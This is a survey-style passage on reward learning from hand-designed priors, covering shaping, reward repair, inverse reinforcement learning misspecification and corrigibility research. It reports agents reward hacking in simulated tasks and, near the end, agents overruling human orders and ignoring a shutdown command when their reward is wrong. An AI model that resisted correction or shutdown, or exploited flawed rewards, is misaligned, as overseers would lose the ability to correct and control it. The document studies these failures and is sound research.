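Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent without shaping makes the same updates as a shaped one if its initial value estimates include the potential. Shaping therefore works like a prior on how good each situation is, and experience gradually replaces that prior. A hand-designed reward used as a prior differs because it is a guess about the goal itself.

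A bad potential cannot change the goal, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that it can slow learning without limit, for instance by steering the agent away from useful states. How well a potential guides the agent also depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the task's own rewards, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

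Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the hand-written reward as the goal and used a reward inferred from demonstrations only as a shaping potential. Poor demonstrations then affect where the agent explores first but not what counts as success. In a maze with suboptimal demonstrations, the shaped agent did worse than an unshaped one in the first episode, with an average reward of −7,973 against −3,730, but much better over the whole run, with −93,592 against −151,526.

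They also tested a potential that depended on the action and changed during training, and wrote that the guarantee still held. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work showed that it did not. A potential that depends only on the state shifts the values of all actions in that state equally, so their ranking stays the same. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a potential that depends on the action can change this ranking, unless the agent adds the potential back before it chooses an action.

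Language models can write potentials too. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one write short programs that estimate a robot's progress from camera images, and kept the program that best fitted five demonstrations. They used its output as a potential on top of a reward of 1 for success. After 20 minutes of training, a real robot arm opened a box and inserted a peg, succeeding in all 20 attempts at each task. With the success reward alone, it completed neither task in that time. After an hour of training, the arm unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts with the potential and in none with the success reward alone.

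Xu, Sun and colleagues write that their design rules out reward hacking by construction, but it does so only relative to the success reward, which comes from a classifier. A shaped agent has as much reason as an unshaped one to exploit anything that fools the classifier. The design also adds bonuses for milestones, which the agent keeps even if it later drops the object. In a task that ends, the guarantee holds only if the credit left over at the end is zero. Their proof assumes an endless task, so it does not show whether the guarantee holds here.

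### When the prior is part of the goal

Potential-based shaping preserves a goal that the designer already trusts, but there is no such goal while a learner is still correcting the reward. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao and colleagues make the hand-designed reward part of the goal, so the agent maximises this fixed prior plus a small learned correction.

The difference matters even for simple rewards. One of their hand-written priors subtracts the distance between a robot's hand and an object from the reward at every step. An agent that maximised only this prior would do best by keeping its hand on the object. Used as a potential, the same distance would reward the agent once for approaching the object and penalise it for retreating. This would guide the hand to the object just as well, but the agent could then learn what to do with the object only from human data.

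Cao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In six tasks, the agent had direct access to positions and speeds and had to press a button, sweep a puck into a hole, open a door, unlock a door, or walk on two or four legs. The other two repeated the button and puck tasks with camera images. A scripted teacher supplied the preference comparisons in all eight tasks.

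The main competitor was PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from comparisons. It normally begins with a phase in which the agent tries to reach as many different states as possible, so that the first comparisons are varied. Residual Reward Models skip this phase and rely on the prior to produce behaviour worth comparing.

The researchers tried priors from three sources:

- **Hand-written:** for most manipulation tasks, the negative distance from hand to object plus that from object to goal, and for walking, a penalty for not being upright.
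- **Language model:** a reward that GPT-5 wrote from a one-line description and the environment's source code, without seeing the benchmark's own reward. The researchers kept the best of five candidates and never revised it.
- **Demonstrations:** a reward inferred by adversarial IRL, usually from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained on the true reward.

All of them beat PEBBLE on the manipulation tasks. When positions were available, GPT-5's rewards led to the highest success rates and the fastest learning, and the hand-written ones came close. On the walking tasks, the agent learned more slowly with GPT-5's prior than with the hand-written one.

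GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker suggests why. It uses the right quantities (speed, uprightness and height) but adds them up, while the benchmark multiplies posture by speed. A walker that stands still at the right height therefore gets half of the maximum under GPT-5's reward but only a sixth under the benchmark's. Speeding up from 0 to 0.25 metres per second adds only about 0.01 points out of 2 to GPT-5's reward. That reward also falls if the robot walks faster than 1 metre per second, which the benchmark doesn't penalise. Cao and colleagues blame the slow learning on these flaws, but standing still also fully satisfies the hand-written prior, so the reward for standing cannot be the whole explanation.

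### What the prior contributes to exploration

Cao and colleagues also trained agents on the prior alone to separate its effect from that of the correction. In the button and door-unlocking tasks, these agents succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the correction, agents reached 100%, even when the prior covered only the distance from hand to object. In the camera tasks, the hand-written and GPT-5 priors had no access to the object's current position. Agents trained on these priors alone almost never succeeded, but agents trained with the correction solved both tasks.

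They then tested useless and wrong priors. With a prior of zero everywhere, the method trailed PEBBLE at first because the agent had neither a prior nor PEBBLE's exploratory phase to guide it. A prior of random values did little lasting damage. The agent still reached 100% when the hand-written prior's sign was reversed, so that it rewarded moving away from the button. The reversed prior dominated the total reward for about 30,000 steps, but by 50,000 steps the learned reward agreed with the teacher on nearly every comparison. In the door-unlocking task, the agent also recovered, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE.

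This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, and a distance with the wrong sign still measures distance, so the network only has to learn that lower values are better. The teacher's true reward also rises gradually as the hand approaches the button, so comparing two failed attempts still shows which direction is right. The experiment does not test an engineer's mistake that hides a whole region of useful behaviour.

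The demonstration-based prior did worse than the other two in several settings, although its demonstrations came from an expert. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of situations that successful demonstrations cover. Early in training, the agent spends most of its time outside that range, where the inferred reward gives little guidance and the correction has to supply nearly everything. A manually specified distance, by contrast, gives guidance at any hand position.

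On the four-legged robot, however, the demonstration-based prior led to higher returns, but with more variation between runs. It was also the best prior with camera images, partly because it came with a network already trained to process them. When the researchers gave the other methods the same network, the demonstration-based prior still learned faster, but the hand-written and GPT-5 priors overtook it.

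### Wrong labels, few labels and real people

The prior made the learner less sensitive to wrong labels. Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of noise in the button task. A *stochastic* teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mostly when the two segments are similar in quality. A *mistaken* teacher gives the opposite answer at a fixed rate, even when the better segment is obvious. The table shows final success rates in per cent.

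| Method | Stochastic teacher | 10% mistaken | 15% mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written prior | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 prior | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Demonstration-based prior | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The method without a prior is PEBBLE in the stochastic column and MRN, another preference-based method, in the other two. The gap between 98.8% and 16.0% is therefore a comparison with MRN on a single task. It probably arises because wrong labels can distort the correction but not the prior, so the agent keeps moving towards the button. Even with the hand-written prior, the success rate fell by more than half when the share of mistaken labels rose from 10% to 15%.

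The method also worked better than PEBBLE when there were fewer labels. The standard schedule was 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. When each round had only 5 comparisons, or rounds came only every 20,000 steps, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. The method stayed at or above 85% with the hand-written and GPT-5 priors, but it performed poorly with the demonstration-based prior when each round had few comparisons.

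In a test with human labels, five volunteers judged pairs of animations of a robot opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. With only the hand-to-object distance as its prior, the method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. The volunteers could see each segment's true return on the screen as a reference for unclear cases, though it would not be available outside a benchmark. Cao and colleagues report that people often preferred the segment with the lower return because the other looked clumsy, so they did not simply follow the returns.

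For the real-robot tests, the researchers trained policies in simulation, using scripted comparisons rather than human labels, and then ran them on a physical arm without further training. The results therefore show how well the policies transfer. The priors were again crude. For reaching, the prior measured distance along a single axis, and for the other tasks, the distance from hand to cube.

| Task | Training steps in simulation | Success without a prior (PEBBLE) | Success with a hand-written prior |
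|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 100,000 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 400,000 | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and move | 400,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pick up and move | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick up and move | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

In reaching and pushing, PEBBLE nearly caught up by the end. In the pick-up task it never succeeded, probably because an agent without a prior rarely gets its hand around the cube, so the teacher has no successful grasps to prefer. A prior that only brings the hand to the cube makes grasps more common. (The paper gives 100 attempts per entry, but figures such as 33.3% are impossible with 100 attempts. All of them would fit 60.)

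### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

In these robot tasks, an agent that maximises the prior at least gets close to the object. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied hand-designed rewards that lead the agent somewhere useless. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR), adds a *reference policy*, an existing way of acting that need not be good. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the hand-designed reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
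2. Run this policy and the reference policy $k$ times each.
3. Ask which trajectory is better in every pair that contains one trajectory from each policy, which makes $k^2$ comparisons.
4. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons so far, and return to the first step.

Step 4 uses the loss with two fading penalties, which corrects a wrong ranking mostly by lowering the reward of the worse trajectory. The weight of the penalties is 10 divided by the number of pairs that the hand-designed reward ranks correctly, so with 361 such pairs it is about 0.03. An odd side effect is that the penalties stay strong for longer when the hand-designed reward is usually wrong, because the count of correctly ranked pairs then grows slowly.

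Suppose, in an example adapted from the paper, that a delivery van can take any of 100 routes. The hand-designed reward ranks the tunnel first and the bridge second, but the bridge is actually best, the ring road is second best and the tunnel is poor. The reference policy always takes the ring road. In the first round the van takes the tunnel, and people prefer the ring road to the tunnel. PBRR lowers the tunnel's reward below the ring road's. The bridge then has the highest reward, so the van finds the best route after one comparison. If the learner compared random pairs of routes instead, it would need 50 comparisons on average before one included the tunnel.

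If the learner had raised the ring road's reward above the tunnel's, the van would have settled on the ring road. Lowering rewards keeps untried routes attractive, so the agent tries them.

PBRR can also stop improving before it finds the best option. Suppose a coastal road is even better than the bridge, but the hand-designed reward ranks it low. The van takes the bridge, and people prefer it to the ring road, but the hand-designed reward already ranks those two routes that way. The reward therefore stays the same, and the van never tries the coastal road.

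### Four environments that invite reward hacking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulated environments from earlier research on reward hacking.

| Environment | Flaw in the hand-designed reward | Behaviour it leads to | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real government strategies |
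| Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes | Measures financial cost instead of health risk | Cheap treatment that harms the patient | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Motorway traffic | Measures mean speed instead of commuting time | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few simulated human drives |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Also gives points for standing at a sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

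After two reward updates, PBRR performed much better than every other method in all environments except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. It later outperformed the reference policy in every environment. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with nine seeds to check that the results were not due to luck. In every environment except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round. No competitor was significantly better than PBRR in any round once comparisons had begun.

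One competing method maximised the uncorrected hand-designed reward with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. It did worse than PBRR, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best form of its penalty. Staying close to a mediocre policy limits how good the agent can become, and loosening the penalty lets the agent exploit the flawed reward again.

Learning a reward from scratch was often unstable. In the tomato task, visiting more tomatoes was always better in the first 1,800 comparisons. The learned reward therefore gave a reward for every entry into a tomato square, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit. The agent then stayed on a single tomato square. The hand-designed reward already handled repeat visits correctly, so PBRR did not have to learn this.

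The number of comparisons is a practical problem. Pairing every trajectory with every other produces 361 comparisons per round in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the lockdown task. A program answered all of them from the true reward, with random errors when the two rewards were close. Most comparisons covered complete trajectories, which people might find hard to judge. The researchers also tuned the learning settings of the comparison-based methods on data that included a policy trained on the true reward, which is unavailable in practice.

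### Why following the prior was not enough

Residual Reward Models did poorly in these environments, and the tomato task shows why. The agent starts by heading for the sprinkler, where the hand-designed reward is highest. Three tomatoes lie on the way. The method compares the agent's own trajectories, and those that visit more of these three tomatoes are preferred. The learner therefore raises the reward around them, which gives the agent even more reason to stay in that part of the grid. It never reaches the tomatoes in the upper half, so no comparison includes them.

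PBRR's reference policy waters tomatoes away from the sprinkler. Comparisons with this policy show that standing at the sprinkler is worse, so minimizing the loss lowers the sprinkler's reward. The hand-designed reward was already correct for every tomato, so once the agent no longer prefers the sprinkler, that same reward leads it to all of them.

A prior's accuracy therefore does not determine how well it guides exploration. The tomato reward is wrong only about the sprinkler, but its best policy is useless. Rewarding the agent for reducing the hand-to-cube distance leaves out most of the task, but still helps because it brings the hand to where the task begins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this explains why Residual Reward Models worked so well on robots. Before collecting any labels, an engineer can train an agent on the hand-designed reward alone and see where it goes.

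The comparison does not reproduce the original system exactly, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and mostly compared full trajectories instead of 50-step segments. Comparing full trajectories makes it harder to tell which step was at fault. In a separate test, they gave Residual Reward Models PBRR's loss, and the method still needed more data than PBRR in every environment except traffic. This suggests that exploration is a large part of the problem.

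### Which parts of the method matter

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the reference policy but removed both penalties from the loss, leaving only the standard loss for comparisons, results became less stable and returns fell in all four environments. In the tomato task, the learner raised the reward along the reference policy's path, and the agent began to copy that path instead of looking for other tomatoes. Removing just one of the penalties worsened results only in the lockdown and insulin tasks.

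The reference policy needed little skill, and replacing it with a randomly initialised network left performance largely unchanged. PBRR needs the reference policy to behave differently from the agent, so that comparing the two can expose the flaw in the reward. When half of each batch compared the agent's trajectories with each other instead, learning was slower at first in the tomato and lockdown tasks, although the lockdown agent eventually did better.

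PBRR needed the hand-designed reward to contain some information. When the researchers replaced it with a random network in the tomato task, PBRR never came close to the best return, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases. In the same task, slightly noisier labels made no difference, but PBRR's performance fell when the noise increased enough that a pair the teacher had ranked correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time.

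A corrected reward may be reliable only for the kind of behaviour that people have judged. New agents trained on PBRR's final rewards did well in the traffic, insulin and lockdown tasks. But when the researchers trained the insulin agent for much longer than during the repair, its performance eventually got worse. Longer training may take the agent to situations it had never reached while people were correcting the reward.

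### When the hand-designed reward is too low

PBRR's loss is suited to correcting rewards that are too high in some places, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested rewards they call pessimistic. In the tomato task, they gave three of the nine tomatoes a negative reward. PBRR eventually came close to the best possible return, but it needed more comparisons than with the original flaw. This is expected from its design, because the penalties in the loss hold back increases in reward until those penalties weaken.

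For the traffic task, they removed the points for vehicle speed, which are the main measure of traffic flow in the true reward. One round of comparisons repaired this. In the insulin task, the ordinary hand-designed reward already penalises good but expensive treatment, and PBRR outperformed the alternatives there too.

The lockdown test is less informative about whether PBRR can handle pessimism. The researchers took the true reward and made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller. The altered reward is never lower than the true reward, so it is too optimistic by the paper's definition. PBRR repaired it efficiently, but the evidence that PBRR can handle pessimism comes from the other three environments. Only the tomato test was designed to make the agent avoid something it should seek out.

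### What the theory guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also bound PBRR's *regret*, the total true return the learner loses over $T$ rounds by not yet following the best policy. The bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The bound holds if the true return is a weighted sum of known features and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

This matches the bound for an earlier method that uses no hand-designed reward, except for slightly worse constant factors. The bound does not depend on the quality of the hand-designed reward, so a nearly perfect one and a useless one get the same guarantee. The theorem shows that starting from a hand-designed reward need not worsen the long-run rate of learning, but it does not prove that the prior helps.

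The bound also applies to a different version of PBRR from the one tested in the four environments. The version it covers checks whether comparing the agent with the reference policy is informative enough, and if not, it compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. Finding those two policies is impractical with neural networks, so the researchers left this step out of their tests. Without it, the van in the earlier example may never try the coastal road.

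They did test the full version in three tiny random environments with six states each, and regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, which is consistent with the theorem. They had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires, because the algorithm never rules out any policy when the margin is too wide.

A separate theorem does apply to the version without the extra exploration. It guarantees that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes, that they judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones, and that the corrected reward agrees with every answer. The simulated labels in the experiments did not meet these conditions because they were noisy and based on total reward. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy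 is poor, as a random network would be.

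## How the designer's mistakes survive the learning

Some of the designer's mistakes remain in the learned reward no matter how much human data there is. The data may contain no information about a mistake, the prior may rule out the true reward, or the prior may keep too much weight. The agent may also avoid situations where people would notice that something is wrong.

Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a delivery robot that drives along footpaths. The reward subtracts 0.1 points per metre and nothing extra for mud. It should subtract another full point for each metre of mud, because the robot can get stuck in it.

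### Mud that no demonstrator could have met

If the demonstrations come from a town where every path is paved, mud is like snow in the taxi recordings, and the likelihood does not depend on its weight. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule splits into two separate parts:

$$P(w_{\text{mud}}, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) \propto \left[P(D \mid w_{\text{rest}})\,P(w_{\text{rest}})\right] P(w_{\text{mud}})$$

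The posterior for mud is therefore the same as its prior. No number of demonstrations in this town would change the engineer's weight of zero or the uncertainty around it. An agent that uses only the most probable weights ignores that uncertainty and will treat the first mud it encounters like tarmac.

Suppose people take a dry path of 120 metres instead of a 100-metre shortcut with 10 metres of mud. The engineer's reward gives the shortcut −10 points and the dry path −12, so the maximum-entropy model predicts that people will take the shortcut 88% of the time. If mud's weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the distance weight is fixed, one trip by the dry path lowers the most probable weight for mud from 0 to about −0.5. Ten such trips lower it only to −0.7, because at −0.5 the model already predicts that most people will choose the dry path.

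The recordings contain no mud in either case, so the learner needs information about which routes were open to people. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the learner is wrong about the available options. In one simulated grid world, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and demonstrated one that crossed some lava. The learner assumed that the person could have avoided the lava by never going to the goal, and it inferred a badly wrong reward. In tests with randomly chosen options, wrong assumptions typically did not change the agent's behaviour. In the most extreme cases, though, the person's choice was the worst on the learner's list, which pushed the learner towards the opposite of the true reward.

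If the engineer expects the robot to handle mud and wet sand similarly, the prior can give their weights a correlation of, say, 0.8. With equal standard deviations, evidence that lowers the sand weight by 1 then lowers the mud weight by 0.8, even if no demonstration includes mud. This helps only if the two surfaces are alike.

A prior is also most useful where the data contain no information. If the engineer had given mud its correct weight of −1, the demonstrations from the paved town would have left that weight unchanged too, and it would be the only thing keeping the robot out of the mud. Demonstrations that contain no information about a weight preserve it whether it is right or wrong, and the learner cannot use them to determine which it is.

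### What unlimited data cannot settle

Even if every feature occurs in the demonstrations, several rewards can explain them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) models a learner with unlimited data. The learner ends up with one of the rewards that would produce the observed behaviour if its model of the demonstrator were right.

Potential-based shaping is an example, because one cannot tell from demonstrations whether the reward contains it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of −1,000 at the destination, driving there from the depot loses 900 points, and driving back gains 1,000, discounted to 900. But if people discount by 0.95, the drive back is worth 950 points and every round trip gains 50. A more negative potential can make this gain as large as one likes, however small the difference between the two discount factors.

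Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that, under the standard models of the demonstrator, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one if the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are at all wrong.

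Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful when the model allows for human mistakes. If a reward is almost zero everywhere, it and its negative both predict nearly random behaviour, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. A finite sample of that behaviour may not be enough to tell which reward is right.

These worst-case theorems prove that a misleading reward exists, but they don't establish how often a learner returns one. A prior centred on the engineer's reward would make a stray 1,000-point potential very unlikely. However, the choice between rewards then depends on the prior, so the engineer's guess limits how good the answer can be.

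In their work on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate also examine what such a preference among rewards can achieve. Suppose two rewards predict identical demonstrations but favour different routes once a new road opens. Any fixed rule for choosing between them picks the same reward whichever is true, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Changing the prior can only change which case that is. If the aim is only to get close to the true reward, the rule can pick a reward between the two, but this at best halves the largest possible error.

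Assuming that the true reward is ordinary does not help either. If the effects of actions may change, every reward has a counterpart that fits the demonstrations equally well but ranks policies very differently after the change.

A guarantee is possible if the true reward and the learned one must both belong to a restricted set. For example, many of the troublesome pairs disappear if rewards may depend only on the state and the action, not on the next state. With a known prior distribution, the guarantee is probabilistic. If the true reward lies in the set with probability 95%, the learner always returns a member of the set when one fits, and the learner's model is reliable for rewards in the set, then the learned reward is acceptable with probability at least 95%. A smaller set leaves less to learn from the data but is more likely to exclude the true reward.

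With unlimited data, a wrong guess about how consistently people choose the better option is harmless in this theory, because it multiplies the whole learned reward by a constant. It matters when some weights come from the data and others from the prior. Suppose the engineer has correctly set the weights per metre to −0.1 for distance and −1 for mud, so avoiding a metre of mud is worth a detour of ten metres. If people in the paved town choose twice as consistently as the learner assumes, the distance weight converges to −0.2 while the mud weight stays at −1. The robot will then detour only five metres to avoid a metre of mud.

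### True rewards that the prior excludes

A prior can give the true reward a probability of zero, either explicitly or by leaving out a feature that the true reward needs. The learner then becomes confident in the closest reward the prior allows. Suppose people take a quiet route 60% of the time, but the prior contains only two rewards, which predict 20% and 50%. If the two start out equally probable, observing 20 trips, 12 of them by the quiet route, raises the probability of the second reward to 99.9%. This probability is relative to the other candidate, so it is not evidence that either reward is right.

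If the designer leaves out a feature, the learner may attribute its effect to another feature that correlates with it. Suppose the robot's features include shade but not mud, and muddy paths tend to be shady. People who avoid mud will then teach the robot to avoid shade. It will take needless detours around dry, shady paths and drive through mud on sunny paths.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to detect this. It uses the maximum-entropy formula with $\exp(\beta R)$ in place of $\exp(R)$, where $\beta$ expresses confidence in the person, like Ramachandran and Amir's $\alpha$. The method estimates $\beta$ together with the reward's weights, holding the overall size of the weights constant so that the two cannot be confused. The estimate of $\beta$ is high if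 some reward explains the behaviour well, and low for every reward if none does. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstration has no effect, and the learner keeps its prior.

In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward could include efficient movement, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right feature with high confidence. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every reward, because distance from a person was not one of the features.

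The check failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. Other people passed close to the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. The method also had trouble when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, because they lowered it gradually while the robot's feature favoured an immediate drop. A single demonstration of this was ambiguous, but all 12 together identified the right feature.

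### Learning less from corrections that make no sense

Estimating everything together is too slow while a robot is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut for physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm. The robot works out how the push $u$ changed its known features and then finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed them equally. Its confidence is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

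where $k$ is the number of joints and $\lambda$ is how much people are assumed to mind the effort. Suppose $k = 7$, $\lambda = 1$ and the push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, the confidence is 3.5. If it has a squared size of only 1, most of the person's effort went into something the robot doesn't measure, and the confidence drops to 0.39.

The robot converts this confidence into a probability that its features explain the push, using examples for which the researchers knew the answer. It then multiplies the usual change to each weight by this probability, so at a probability of 10%, a change of 0.5 becomes 0.05.

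Another 12 people used the method to correct a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's reward lacked the feature people were trying to correct. In these tasks, the new method brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the intended ones than the standard update, which treats every push as reliable. When the reward included the right feature, the two methods did equally well. In a survey, people reported significantly less unwanted learning with the new method, but no significant difference in whether the robot understood or completed the task.

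This prevents a missing feature from corrupting the weights of other features, but it doesn't fix the mistake. If the engineer forgot about the cup's angle, the robot will keep tilting the cup and ignore the person who tries to straighten it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot can instead stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low, which is a better use of that low confidence if the prior may be wrong.

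Low confidence can also mean that a feature exists but works badly in a new setting. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has never seen a laptop in its present position. The method tries to identify which objects each learned feature depends on. If the feature is missing, the robot asks for data about it. If the feature exists but does not generalise, the method creates extra training examples with the objects in new positions. Without this check, the robot might keep adding near-copies of features it already has, which could introduce misleading correlations.

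### Priors that keep their weight

Sometimes the data contradict the engineer and the prior allows the right answer, but the learning rule never gives the data enough influence. A Gaussian prior of constant strength has less effect as demonstrations accumulate, but the engineer's mistake persists if the learner gives the engineer's value a fixed share or limits how far it can be corrected. Suppose the engineer's weight for mud is 0, the true weight is −1, and the correction can change it by at most 0.5. The learned weight then stops at −0.5. With 10 metres of mud ahead, the robot will accept a detour of up to 50 metres, although one of up to 100 metres would be worthwhile. A learner that always averages the engineer's weight equally with the weight estimated from the data will also end up at −0.5.

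How long the prior lasts also depends on how reliable the robot assumes the person is. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns a reward from a person's orders. They proved that if the robot fits the reward without a prior, a wrong assumption about how often the person errs doesn't change its actions. The same mistake can change the actions of a robot that uses the average reward under its posterior. If that robot assumes too much human error, it gives each order too little weight, so the prior dominates for longer than it should.

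Estimating the person's reliability from the same data can make this worse, because a strong prior on the engineer's reward leads the learner to attribute unexpected choices to the person's unreliability rather than the engineer's mistake. Suppose the prior gives the engineer's reward 99% and the true reward 1%. People repeatedly choose one of two options, which has a probability of 5% under the engineer's reward and 95% under the true one. If the learner treats these choice probabilities as fixed, the true reward becomes more probable than the engineer's after two choices. Now suppose the learner also starts with a 50% probability that people choose at random. After one choice, that probability rises to 89%, and the true reward takes eight choices to overtake the engineer's.

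Bobu and colleagues used a uniform prior over rewards in their demonstration experiments, so those experiments do not test this problem. Their shortcut for physical corrections largely avoids it, because it estimates reliability from the push and its effects without using the reward's current weights. A push that contradicts the engineer's reward but makes sense under another available one can therefore still count in full.

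### Paths that the agent avoids

Suppose the engineer has also given gravel a penalty of 0.2 points per metre, although the robot handles gravel well. A 60-metre gravel path and a 120-metre paved path lead to the same door. The hand-designed reward is −18 for the gravel path and −12 for the paved one, so a robot that maximises it always takes the paved path. Even a robot that chose according to the maximum-entropy formula would take the gravel path only about once in 400 trips.

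If people correct the reward by judging the robot's trips, they will rarely or never see the robot on gravel. Interventions are even less likely to help, because a person who takes over to prevent accidents has no reason to interrupt a safe but needless detour. The learner may even count the uninterrupted trips as approval. Recorded demonstrations do not have this problem if the demonstrators used gravel paths.

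If a reward is too high somewhere, the mistake tends to show up because the agent is drawn there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rely on this by mainly lowering rewards at first. If a reward is too low, the agent stays away and produces no evidence of the mistake. Cao and colleagues' robot could recover from a reversed prior because people had failed attempts to compare, but if a robot never enters a gravel path, people have no attempts on gravel to compare.

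### When the agent overrules a person

An agent with a wrong reward may also reject direct instructions. Refusing can be useful, since a self-driving car should not hand over control when a child accidentally switches on manual mode. Milli and colleagues prove that if people sometimes give bad orders and the agent's model of them is correct, an agent that acts on its average posterior reward does at least as well on average as one that always obeys.

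The benefit depends on the model being correct. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than they would have by always obeying. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than those with the correct set, and still learned to do better than robots that always obeyed. None of these robots had a hand-designed prior. They fitted the reward to the orders alone, and a robot that does this follows a person's first order whenever some available reward would make that order the best choice.

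A prior removes this guarantee. The learner that started with 80% probability on the reward for short travel times still gave it 57% after one slower trip with fewer turns. If that trip had been the person's first order, an agent that acts on the more probable reward would have refused it. The refusal would be a mistake if the person, rather than the engineer, was right about the reward.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which no action by the person can correct the robot in time. The two take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot gives that shape a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape would do this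 half the time, so the robot's probability for the right shape rises only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The robot then puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have added a block at the side, also completing the wrong shape. This happens whenever the robot starts by giving the wrong shape a probability of more than two thirds. If the person wanted the same shape every time, the robot would eventually learn it over repeated tasks, but each failure does some harm.

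Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that people choose actions with its response in mind. Someone who wants one block on top and one at the side has a good reason to start on top, because even a naive robot will usually finish that shape correctly. Starting at the side therefore signals the other shape. In the ideal case, the robot becomes certain after one block, as long as its prior gave the right shape some probability, however small. This result assumes that the person chooses almost perfectly, and it covers only tasks in which people can signal every goal without losing anything.

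Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that uncertainty about the reward does not make an agent accept shutdown if all the rewards it considers share a mistake. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person knows the reward and an agent has to infer it. In Carey's example, a safe action earns 1 point, while a risky action earns 2 points half the time and loses 50 otherwise. Only the person knows which case applies. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the agent expects the risky action to earn either 2 or 54 points.

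An agent with this error is uncertain about the reward, but the risky action looks better to it than the safe one in both cases, so it ignores the person's advice. It also ignores an order to shut down after taking the risky action, because shutting down scores zero. The error coincides with the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers the score by 2.5 points on average. No outcome of the game is worth more than 2 points, so the expected score is negative whatever the person does. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

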